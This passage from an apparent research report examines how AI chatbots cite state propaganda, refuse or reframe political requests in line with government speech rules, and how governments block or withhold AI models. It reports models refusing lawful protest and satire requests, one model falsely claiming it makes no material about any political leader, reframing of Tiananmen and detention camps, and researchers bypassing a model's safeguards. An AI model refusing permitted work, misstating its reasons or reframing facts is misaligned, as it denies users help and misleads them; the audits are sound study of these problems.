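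Meta AI's refusals show that a company can comply. But RSF asked for the banned outlets by name, so its test shows what a determined reader can get but not how often other users receive the same material. Such a reader could usually open RT's own site anyway, so a chatbot mainly saves them effort by finding and summarizing the articles.

Traffic figures suggest that few people follow the links. AI chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last three months of 2025, according to Insight News Media research in Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026). That is about 100,000 visits a month, a small number for services with hundreds of millions of users. The count excludes people who read the answer but didn't click.

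### Why the rates differ

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank in Washington, reports that 57% of the chatbot answers it collected for *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) cited state-aligned media, the highest published rate. In October and November 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions each on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan. A third of the questions were neutral, such as "What happened in Ukraine today?", and the rest favoured one side. Each prompt ended with an instruction to cite sources.

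Al Jazeera, which the Qatari government largely funds, probably accounts for much of the 57%. The chatbots cited it 228 times in roughly 540 answers, so it could have appeared in as many as three quarters of the answers behind that figure. Including it is defensible, since State Media Monitor also rates it as state-controlled, but the 57% does not measure Russian or Chinese propaganda. For neutral questions about Ukraine, FDD found the Russian news agency TASS or the pro-Russian Pravda sites in 20% of cases.

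FDD also warns that the cited articles are often more extreme than the answers, but its main example is weak. ChatGPT said Israel controlled more than 50% of Gaza, while the headlines it linked to gave 70% and 81%. Those headlines referred to no-go zones and areas under displacement orders, which are broader categories than military control.

ISD tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek with a total of 300 queries about the war in Ukraine. ISD's *Talking Points* reports Russian state-attributed content in 18% of the responses; ISD did not look for other countries' sources. The queries covered five topics in five languages, with neutral, biased and malicious questions. That makes 75 combinations per chatbot, or 300 in total, so ISD apparently tested each combination only once.

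Joseph Bodnar of ISD described the results at a March 2026 event, transcribed in FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026). The chatbots cited Russian state media more often when the questions were more biased. ChatGPT did worst and Gemini best. The language of the question made no significant difference, although it mattered greatly in Waight and colleagues' audits. The two findings are compatible because ISD counted the sources that chatbots cited, while Waight and colleagues judged how favourable the answers were.

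In a test that Euronews (2026) reported in July, researchers wrote prompts in English, German and French based on stories from one sanctioned outlet, R-FBI, which had claimed, for example, that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. All five models tested cited the outlet favourably at least once, and 16.6% of the responses used its material in a way that could help its propaganda.

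Greene and Shapiro, in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, criticize earlier researchers for testing few questions, not explaining how they wrote them and ignoring how a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. In May 2026, Greene and Shapiro published an automated, repeatable method and used it to check whether five prominent models echoed Kremlin narratives, gave Moscow's view without correcting it or cited known propaganda outlets. They found substantially lower rates than earlier tests had suggested, and such answers were particularly rare when the questions resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine.

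Their result better reflects what most people see. Leading questions still matter, because some users ask them sincerely. Someone who asks a chatbot about "NATO's proxy war", as FDD's researchers did, is likely to get more Russian sources than someone who asks about the war in Ukraine. As with Western radio, some of the people who receive the most foreign state media were already looking for it.

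### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of sites, unrelated to the Soviet party newspaper, that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin posts under local-looking names. Speakers at the FDD event said it targeted more than 80 countries and had published seven million articles. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) reports that the network also keeps sanctioned material in circulation. A chatbot that excluded RT's own domains could therefore still retrieve RT's stories.

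Researchers disagree about why chatbots cite these sites. Some think the network floods the web to influence AI systems, a tactic known as LLM grooming. Others blame data voids, subjects on which a search finds little reliable material. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes both explanations. It cites, as a case of deliberate grooming, a test in which NewsGuard, which rates news sites, gave ten leading chatbots false claims the network had spread.

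A test like NewsGuard's can't settle the dispute, because even a high failure rate would fit both explanations. Reputable sites rarely discuss an invented story until someone debunks it, so a search for the story will mostly find the sites that spread it, whether or not anyone meant to influence a chatbot.

There is some evidence of intent. Bodnar pointed to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida police officer now in Russia who runs hundreds of fake news sites. Dougan has complained that AI models have a Western bias and said they need training from a Russian perspective. But as far as Bodnar knew, no chatbot had cited any of Dougan's sites, even though they publish a lot. Bodnar thinks Russian strategy and data voids both play a part.

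The voids can be much larger for a chatbot than for a person. FDD cites a study by BuzzStream, a public relations firm, which found that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from fetching their pages for answers. A search engine can rank a New York Times article highly without reading past the paywall, but a chatbot needs the text. When FDD asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, Claude cited a Pravda site, though no Pravda sites appeared in the first 100 Google results. Newspapers have covered that subject heavily, so Claude probably couldn't open much of their coverage.

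FDD's tests also suggest that Pravda citations come more from the search tool than from the model's training. When the researchers sent questions through the companies' developer interfaces instead of the ordinary chat page, Pravda citations fell to about a fifth of the earlier rate. FDD couldn't explain the difference, and the models may not have been identical. But such a large drop would be surprising if training on Pravda articles were the main cause.

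A better test would ask chatbots the same questions repeatedly over time. If data voids are the main cause, chatbots should cite the Pravda network less once reputable sites cover a subject and let chatbots read that coverage. If flooding works by itself, citations should rise with the number of articles the network publishes, even on subjects where good sources are available. Current evidence favours the data-void explanation, though the network may well have been built to exploit those voids.

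Companies could act without waiting for an answer. Researchers have catalogued the Pravda sites, and Bodnar suggests ranking them lower or labelling them as state-affiliated instead of removing them. People would have to maintain the list. When FDD asked Claude to identify the state-aligned outlets among its sources, it missed Iran's Press TV and added a Cuban agency that wasn't on the list.

### Filtering the training data

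Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, filtered Russian state propaganda out of the data for TildeOpen, its open-weight model for European languages, before training it. Filtering at this stage makes sense because a developer can't easily remove the influence of particular texts from a finished model without damaging it. It also protects people who run the model on their own computers. But a product built on the model could still retrieve web pages containing propaganda.

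A developer can filter state text out of training data by web address or by wording. Blocking the addresses of state outlets is simple, but if Russian state text spreads as Chinese state text does, most copies are on other sites. Matching the wording would catch more of those copies, but it could also remove independent reports that quote an official statement at length and articles that quote propaganda to refute it. A model trained without either might know less about what the Russian government claims and be worse at recognizing those claims.

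Removing pages from controlled outlets would take out the largest share of text in small languages. About 60% of the Belarusian state media pages that Li and colleagues found came from these outlets, so a developer who removed them would lose nearly 5% of all the Belarusian web text in the collection. In Uyghur the loss would be about 10%. Some of those pages carry weather, sport and local news, which a model could use to learn the language.

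Tilde's filter has a narrow target, but a developer that wanted to treat all governments alike would need a general list of state outlets. If it removed every outlet rated as controlled in State Media Monitor's 2025 ratings, it would exclude VOA and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty as well as RT and Sputnik.

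## Audits of AI refusals: how speech restrictions travel in models

Governments can influence AI answers in other countries through what they forbid as well as what they publish. If a developer trains a model to follow one country's speech rules, it may refuse the same requests from users in countries where those rules don't apply.

### What China requires of developers

China's rules are unusually explicit about politics. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them from inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the same article also prohibits content that endangers national security, harms the nation's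 image, incites separatism or undermines social stability. A cautious company could apply categories this broad to almost any criticism of the government.

Before launch, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

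The regulator also audits models to see how often they respond acceptably to politically sensitive questions. It tightened enforcement in a campaign from April to July 2025. Afterwards, it reported that the Chinese company BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that another Chinese company, 360, had got better at blocking politically sensitive content.

Article 2 of the rules exempts services that a company does not offer to the public in China, so Pan and Xu are too broad when they write that all Chinese models need government approval before release. A Chinese developer could legally give foreigners a less restricted model, but training one model for both markets is presumably cheaper. Restrictions that reach foreign users may therefore be an unintended result of compliance at home.

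### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations with each. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had individually blocked. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

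Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American range, so inaccuracy is weaker evidence of censorship than refusal.

The Chinese models refused more often than the American ones, but the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. If the cause were different training data or fewer resources, the gap should have appeared on every subject. The difference between Chinese and American models was also much larger than the difference between each model's refusal rates in Chinese and English.

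ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the 2023 rules took effect. This fits the idea that regulation increased refusals, but ChatGLM also came out of academia, which may have made its developers less cautious. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the gap. Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how current Chinese models compare with one another.

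### Changing only the country

A high refusal rate may mean only that a model is cautious about everything. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten newer models: four from China, four from the United States and two small open-weight ones. It compared 58 harmful political requests, on topics such as election manipulation and press censorship, with 58 non-political requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests.

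That result depended heavily on the choice of models. Without GPT-4o and Gemini, the 18.4-point difference became −0.9 points. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four, about a quarter produced a difference at least as large as the actual split by country. Liu and colleagues rightly conclude that comparisons by country of origin are weak evidence here. This concern applies less to Pan and Xu, whose Chinese and American refusal rates did not overlap, but they also tested few models.

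The better test compared each model's responses to different versions of the same request. Liu and colleagues wrote 72 lawful, nonviolent requests from an imagined ordinary citizen about subjects such as the minimum wage, pensions and voter identification. Each came in three versions that differed only in the names of the cities and the government, making 216 in all. The table shows the percentage that the models explicitly refused in English.

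| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese model Kimi supplied a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined to help and recommended official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because the same model received the same request. The American models also treated China differently, though to a much smaller extent. The experiment doesn't show why Kimi does so.

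Half of the requests asked for help organizing other people, for instance in a protest, boycott or strike, and half asked for help with research or writing that the citizen would do alone. The Chinese models refused 59.7% of the organizing requests and 32.6% of the solo requests. Even when the requests supported the government, they refused 53.7% of those for organizing and 23.6% of those for solo work. For non-political events, such as a charity book drive, the refusal rate was only 8 points higher for organizing than for solo work.

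This resembles what earlier researchers found on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could mobilize people. The models are less selective, and refused 42% of requests that criticized the government without trying to organize anyone. They could generally tell the difference. When asked only to classify such requests, three of the four correctly labelled them as non-mobilizing 95.2% of the time. Developers may prefer models that refuse too much, because the regulator is unlikely to punish them for it.

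The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries was about 62 points in English and about 20 in Chinese. Part of the reason is that the models deflected more often in Chinese, recommending official channels or giving heavily qualified help in 23% of their Chinese answers and 2% of their English ones. Counting deflections as refusals widened the gap in Chinese, but it was still smaller than in English.

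### Servers and weights

A developer can restrict a hosted service with software on its servers that checks questions and answers. It can also train the model to refuse, which puts the restriction in the weights. The radio comparison depends on which method the developer used.

A restriction on the developer's servers affects only people who use that service, much as a groundwave jammer worked only locally. Someone who runs the same model on another company's machines never encounters the restriction.

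A restriction in the weights goes wherever people copy the model, and it does not weaken with distance. It can end up in a customer-service tool or a writing app whose makers don't know it is there. It can also outlast the rule that led to it. When the Soviet Union switched off its jammers in November 1988, the interference stopped within hours, but if China repealed its rules, copies already downloaded would keep refusing until someone changed their weights or replaced them.

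In an early audit of DeepSeek, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked the company's R1 model to comment, in Chinese, on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the reasoning with the answer. Twelve topics (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning addressed the topic but the answer contained none of its key words. Neither happened with 20 topics unrelated to China.

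The 1.9% is not directly comparable to the 36% that Pan and Xu found for DeepSeek, because the two studies defined refusal differently. Qiu and colleagues counted a hard refusal only when the model gave no reasoning and no real reply, while Pan and Xu also counted polite sentences declining to answer. The topics also differed, and many of the 646 concerned milder matters such as culture, education and the economy.

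Qiu and colleagues also tried to estimate what R1 would have written without suppression, by giving its reasoning to another DeepSeek model and comparing that model's answers with R1's. R1's answers more often lacked words such as "transparency" and "government". This part of the audit is less convincing because the missing words also included "suggestion", "improve" and "dimension". The second model may therefore have been reviewing the reasoning as a piece of writing instead of answering the question.

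They warned that products built on DeepSeek's weights could inherit its restrictions, but they couldn't show that this happens because they used the company's own service. The error messages, which read "Content Exists Risk", probably came from a filter on the servers. The off-topic answers could have come from that filter or from the weights.

Stronger evidence comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The board, which rules on Meta's content decisions, tested two DeepSeek models on Google's cloud instead of DeepSeek's servers, with Google's optional content filters switched off. Both models still refused many requests for political criticism, and whenever they answered whether there were good reasons to protest against Chinese authorities, they said no. These restrictions are almost certainly in the models' weights. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report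 in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* that earlier research on R1 had reached the same conclusion.

A government that bans DeepSeek's app therefore leaves these restrictions in place in any domestic product that uses the downloaded model.

### Reframing instead of refusing

Yang and colleagues studied nine open-weight models that can read images, seven of them Chinese. They used pictures of politically sensitive subjects, along with some text-only questions, and collected 21,708 answers in Chinese and English. They looked for refusals and for reframing, meaning answers that advanced the Chinese government's account of the subject. One model described the tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989 as a "military parade". Another answer called a detention facility a "vocational skills education and training center".

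Reframing was more common than refusal (10.9% of answers versus 4.1%). It was also about three times as common in Chinese as in English, and every model reframed more often in Chinese, including the two from outside China. Chinese state media in the training data may be part of the reason.

The difference between Chinese and other models is less certain. Two AI systems judged all the answers. The first found that the Chinese models reframed 3.2 times as often as the others, while the second found a ratio of 1.6. The ratio was also 1.6 in a sample of 200 answers labelled by three human experts. With only two non-Chinese models, the comparison between models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The AI judges also missed more than half of the reframing that most of the experts saw, so the true rates are probably higher than the published ones.

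The change is clearest across four successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reframing rose from 4.8% of answers to 7.2%, then 21.4% and 33.0%. Refusals fell from 9.0% to 5.4% and 2.0% before rising to 4.6%. Yang and colleagues think censorship is moving from refusals, which users can see, to reframing, which they can't.

That may be right, but four models are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in size and design. Newer models may also recognize more of the people and events in the pictures. A model can't reframe the Tiananmen Square crackdown if it doesn't recognize it, so better recognition could explain some of the increase.

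Reframing is harder to notice than jamming. A listener who heard a buzz over Radio Liberty knew that somebody was interfering and could look for another frequency, but a user who reads a fluent, misleading description gets no such warning. Auditors can miss it too, since a search for typical refusal phrases caught only 4.6% of the reframed answers. A falling refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a developer has relaxed its restrictions.

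### American models and other governments' critics

Models from American companies also treat governments unequally. In March 2026, the Oversight Board tested ten models from six developers. Nic Suzor, Elsa Meany and Jacob Silver led the study, which covered five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The researchers sent their requests in English from an Australian internet address. Meta funds the board through an independent trust and made one of the models, but the board says the company had no role in the research.

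When asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused on average 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. Refusal rates differed widely between models, as the figures for eight of them show.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
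| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all five flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III. It refused every request for flyers against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the Saudi crown prince. Some of its refusals falsely stated that it didn't make such material about any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. But a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused, and the study does not show that any of these governments had asked an American company for anything.

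Local law can't fully explain the refusals. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer requested against President Erdoğan, even though Turkey enforces its speech restrictions. The models may have responded to how sensitive a subject seemed, which only partly matches what the law forbids.

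When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones. They advised against protesting more often in restrictive places, but they mentioned risk in their reasoning for 57% of those answers, compared with 12% for permissive places. Some of the refusals may likewise have come from training meant to protect users.

The Oversight Board argues that such refusals extend repressive laws into free countries, and gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane who want a flyer about China or Saudi Arabia. It did not quite test this, because its flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, which gave some indication that the user was there and in danger. The limerick request contained no such statement, and most models refused it less often. A fairer test would place the protest in Brisbane and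 change only the government it was about.

Several months later, Liu and colleagues tested mostly newer American models, which still refused 22.9% of requests about China but none about foreign democracies. The requests about China also placed the activity there, so it is again unclear whether the models would refuse users elsewhere.

The Oversight Board wants developers to publish their responses to government requests and to tell users when a law or government pressure has affected an answer. Such notices would help with restrictions that a company chose, but a developer can't disclose a restriction it doesn't know its model picked up from training text. The Associated Press emailed several AI companies for their reactions when it reported the Board's findings in July, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026).

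## Government measures: blocking, licensing and withholding AI

Governments also decide whether people can reach a foreign AI system. Some block it at their own border, others require a licence, and in June 2026 the United States ordered a company to withhold two models from every foreigner. Most of these measures are recent and some are only proposals, so there is much less evidence on evasion than there is for radio jamming.

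### China and the resale of American models

In China, both the government and the American companies restrict access to the leading American models. The 2023 rules require registration before launch, and Article 20 lets the internet regulator have other agencies block foreign services that break Chinese law. In July 2024, OpenAI began cutting off access to its programming interface, which lets other software send questions to its models, in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, and in countries such as Iran, North Korea and Russia. Western broadcasters responded to jamming by adding transmitters, whereas a ChatGPT user in China has to get around OpenAI's restrictions as well as the government's.

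China's regulator has mostly punished resellers. Feng reports in *China names and shames agents offering unauthorised access to ChatGPT* that the authorities penalized several website operators in the first half of 2024. One of them, a small studio in Chongqing with more than ten websites, had offered ChatGPT without a safety assessment. Officials summoned its representatives and ordered them to disable access immediately.

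A larger trade has since developed in relay services, known in China as transfer stations. An operator opens or buys many accounts with an American company, pools them on a server abroad and sells customers its own access keys. When a customer asks a question, the relay forwards it through one of these accounts and sends back the answer, so the American company sees only the relay. According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which summarizes a report by the think tank ChinaTalk, some customers pay as little as 10% of the normal price for Anthropic's Claude.

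The low price comes with risks for customers. TMTPost's *AI中转站的生死一梦*, a contributed column on a Chinese technology site, describes operators who rely on free trial credits, overstate their customers' usage and secretly substitute other models. Customers therefore can't be sure that the foreign model they paid for wrote the answer. The relay can also keep a copy of everything they send.

On 8 June 2026 China's Ministry of State Security warned the public about relay services for foreign AI models. The ministry's *AI Transfer Stations* reports that some operators lack proper qualifications and have weak security. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the ministry advised developers to choose authorized platforms and protect their users' data. The ministry did not tell them to give up relays altogether.

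Police have treated operators more harshly. According to TMTPost's column, a young man built a relay in a weekend in late 2025 and was taking in 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) a month by the third month. Shanghai police arrested him in May 2026 and held him for 37 days on suspicion of illegally obtaining access to models. People in the trade estimated that 60% to 70% of the relays they could find online disappeared in the three months after the crackdown began. This is a rough guess by interested parties, and TMTPost adds that many small sites last only one to three months anyway before reopening under a new name.

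A count from outside China suggests that the trade survived. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000. The increase may reflect a longer search as well as growth in the number of relays. A server count is also weak evidence of how many people use the relays or where those people are.

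Team Cymru looked more closely at one cluster of 304 relays in the United States. More than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to it, or about 13 for each relay. At that rate, all 80,000 relays would have about a million, though this cluster may have been unusually busy. Addresses also don't match users one to one, since one address can serve a whole office and one person can use several. The scan is good evidence that people are getting around the blocks, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many.

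It's also unclear what the customers were doing. Seventeen of the relays sent 58 times as much data to Anthropic as they received from it. Team Cymru thought this could be large-scale automated querying, perhaps for distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers. But distillation depends on collecting answers, which fits poorly with so little data coming back. Programming tools could produce the same ratio, because they send a lot of code with each request and often get a short reply. Jiang reports that Chinese developers want American models mainly because those models are better at coding. The relay data don't suggest that these customers are more interested in foreign news than the students in the Beijing experiment were.

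### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Many of the restrictions on DeepSeek apply only to government staff. At the end of January 2025, Taiwan told its public agencies to stop using the Chinese chatbot, and on 4 February Australia ordered it off federal government devices. Both governments cited security. These orders left everyone else free to use the service, so they have little in common with jamming.

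Italy and South Korea restricted DeepSeek's public service. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority, which had earlier acted against ChatGPT, ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority had asked the companies what data they collected and found their reply completely inadequate. By then the app had disappeared from Italian app stores.

South Korea's measure was milder and shorter. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there on 15 February 2025, on the advice of the country's privacy regulator, and resumed them on 28 April after changing some of its privacy practices. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open, so users had little need to evade the restriction.

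The Italian and South Korean authorities objected to how DeepSeek handled personal data, not to its answers about Tiananmen Square. Their orders applied only to the company's own service and did not cover the downloadable model.

### Russia's draft and Russia's law

In March 2026 Russia's digital development ministry published draft rules that would have let the authorities restrict or ban foreign AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to CADE's *Russia proposes powers to restrict or ban foreign AI tools*, a system could lose access if it did not meet national requirements. Widely used systems might have had to store Russian users' data in the country for up to three years. The ministry also cited "covert manipulation" by algorithms.

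Russia's Federal Law No. 243-FZ, adopted on 26 July 2026, is much less direct. It covers general-purpose models with more than a billion parameters and creates two privileged categories: "sovereign" models, which a Russian company must build entirely by itself, and "national" models, which may contain foreign parts only if those are available under an open licence. Both kinds must process data in Russian data centres and comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". The government may list sectors in which only these models are allowed.

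In *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) interpret the law as not banning foreign models. It can exclude them only indirectly, through the government's list, which they expect to cover state information systems first but which could grow. They also note that Russia's older personal data law could exclude foreign services indirectly, since a service that first collects Russians' data on servers abroad may break that law regardless of the content of its answers.

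Little of this is in force yet. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) explains that general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026 and the obligations on sovereign and national models follow on 1 March 2027. Systems already in use in a restricted sector on that date may stay in use until 1 September 2032 if their data remains in Russia. The authorities have not set any penalties.

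The "national" category could also include models built on Chinese ones. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the major Russian models and found that all except Sber's GigaChat are built on Alibaba's Qwen. Yandex, Russia's largest search company, has acknowledged that it started from Qwen's weights because this took about a tenth of the time. A model could therefore count as Russian while keeping some of the refusals and reframing that Alibaba trained into Qwen, unless the Russian developer trained them out.

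Russia has little need for a new AI law to block a foreign chatbot. Since 2019, internet providers have had to install state-controlled equipment that can intercept and alter traffic. Human Rights Watch's *Russia* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the internet regulator had blocked 469 virtual private networks (VPNs), services that hide which sites a person visits. The authorities were also blocking the three most popular technical standards that VPNs use. Advertising a VPN is illegal, and since September 2025 people can be fined for deliberately searching for "extremist" material.

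Russia's attempts to block the messaging app Telegram give some idea of how well such blocking works. Russia ordered it blocked in 2018, failed and later lifted the ban. The regulator began to restrict it again on 10 February 2026. Between January and February, Telegram lost only 280,000 of its roughly 96 million monthly users in Russia, while WhatsApp lost 9 million. Telegram's figure covers less than three weeks of gradual restrictions, so it is too early to call the second attempt a failure. Meanwhile the government is pushing people towards MAX, a state-approved messenger whose closest Soviet equivalent was the wired loudspeaker. Sellers must preinstall MAX on new phones, and it reached 77.5 million monthly users by February.

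### Companies that turn users away

Some people lose access because the provider refuses to serve them. Anthropic already refused users in mainland China, and since September 2025 it has also refused companies elsewhere whose majority owners are in countries it doesn't serve. A Chinese company therefore isn't allowed to sign up through a subsidiary in Singapore.

Chinese companies including Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, despite Anthropic's restrictions (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*). The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026) attributes the story to the Financial Times, which relied on unnamed sources. Anthropic responded by stepping up its detection of indirect access.

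Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep these users out. In June 2026 it accused Alibaba of the largest distillation attack it had seen, and in September three American security agencies warned that Chinese firms were running such campaigns on a large scale. PYMNTS's *China Weighs Blocking Foreign Access to Top AI Models* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Alibaba barred its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and put it on a list of high-risk software.

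### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The models share an underlying system, but Fable 5 was open to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

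Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as an export control issued on national security grounds. It covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes it as the first known American export control on a particular advanced model.

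Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at short notice, so it responded to the order by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans.

The government was worried about cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor problem because every other model the company tested, including its own small Haiku model, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders can't easily compare its case with Anthropic's.

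The controls lasted 18 days. The government let a group of American organizations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, with further conditions. The company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, and Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back.

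Relays did not help during those 18 days, because Anthropic was not running the model for anyone. A single letter to the company made Fable 5 unavailable in every country on the same evening, which no network of jammers could have done to a radio station. The order worked only because Anthropic had never published the weights.

The US government has also limited access without a formal order. OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners and delayed the public release at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not consider the process "optimal". Such requests are harder to track than export controls because they need no published legal basis and the public may learn of them only if the company discloses them.

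A later American measure, an interim rule that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), released on 15 November, is meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It took effect on 19 November. The rule may make it harder for a Chinese developer to serve foreign users from rented machines in, say, Malaysia, but it does not stop anyone in China from asking an American model a question.

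### China considers closing its own models

China may also restrict its AI exports. On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. (The newsletter item *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) lists X.ai, probably a slip for Z.ai.) The commerce ministry led the talks, which covered closed and open-weight models. One source said officials had also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence.

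Unnamed sources reported these discussions, and the reports describe no rule, date or list of models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing had watched Washington control the release of Mythos and wanted a similar power. This is an analyst's reading, but it is consistent with the timing, since the meetings took place in the month or so after the American order.

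If China banned the publication of new weights, foreign users would still have the old ones. Yandex could keep using its copy of Qwen, but it would fall behind as newer versions stayed in China. The ban could do China considerable harm. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* points out that the restrictions would raise costs for American businesses that depend on cheap Chinese models and weaken Beijing's offer of open models as a development tool for poorer countries.

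### Supplying AI and cutting broadcasters

Both governments also promote their AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting American AI as complete packages of chips, models and applications, with help from federal lending agencies. Three days later, in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization and offered to share Chinese technology with developing countries. Neither announcement is evidence that people abroad have used American or Chinese models as a result.

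Each government's restrictions weaken its own case to foreign buyers. A foreign ministry that relied on Fable 5 in June 2026 would have lost access to it after three days. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. The November chip rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, all plausible customers for American AI. Companies headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exemption.

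The United States cut the stations it had funded since the Cold War while it was planning to export AI. On 14 March 2025, Trump ordered the US Agency for Global Media, which runs VOA and funds Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), to shrink to the minimum the law required. VOA put almost all its staff on leave the next day. The agency also cancelled RFE/RL's grant. Writing soon afterwards in *The end of Radio Liberty*, Mironenko repeated unverified reports that the Russian staff would lose their jobs within two weeks.

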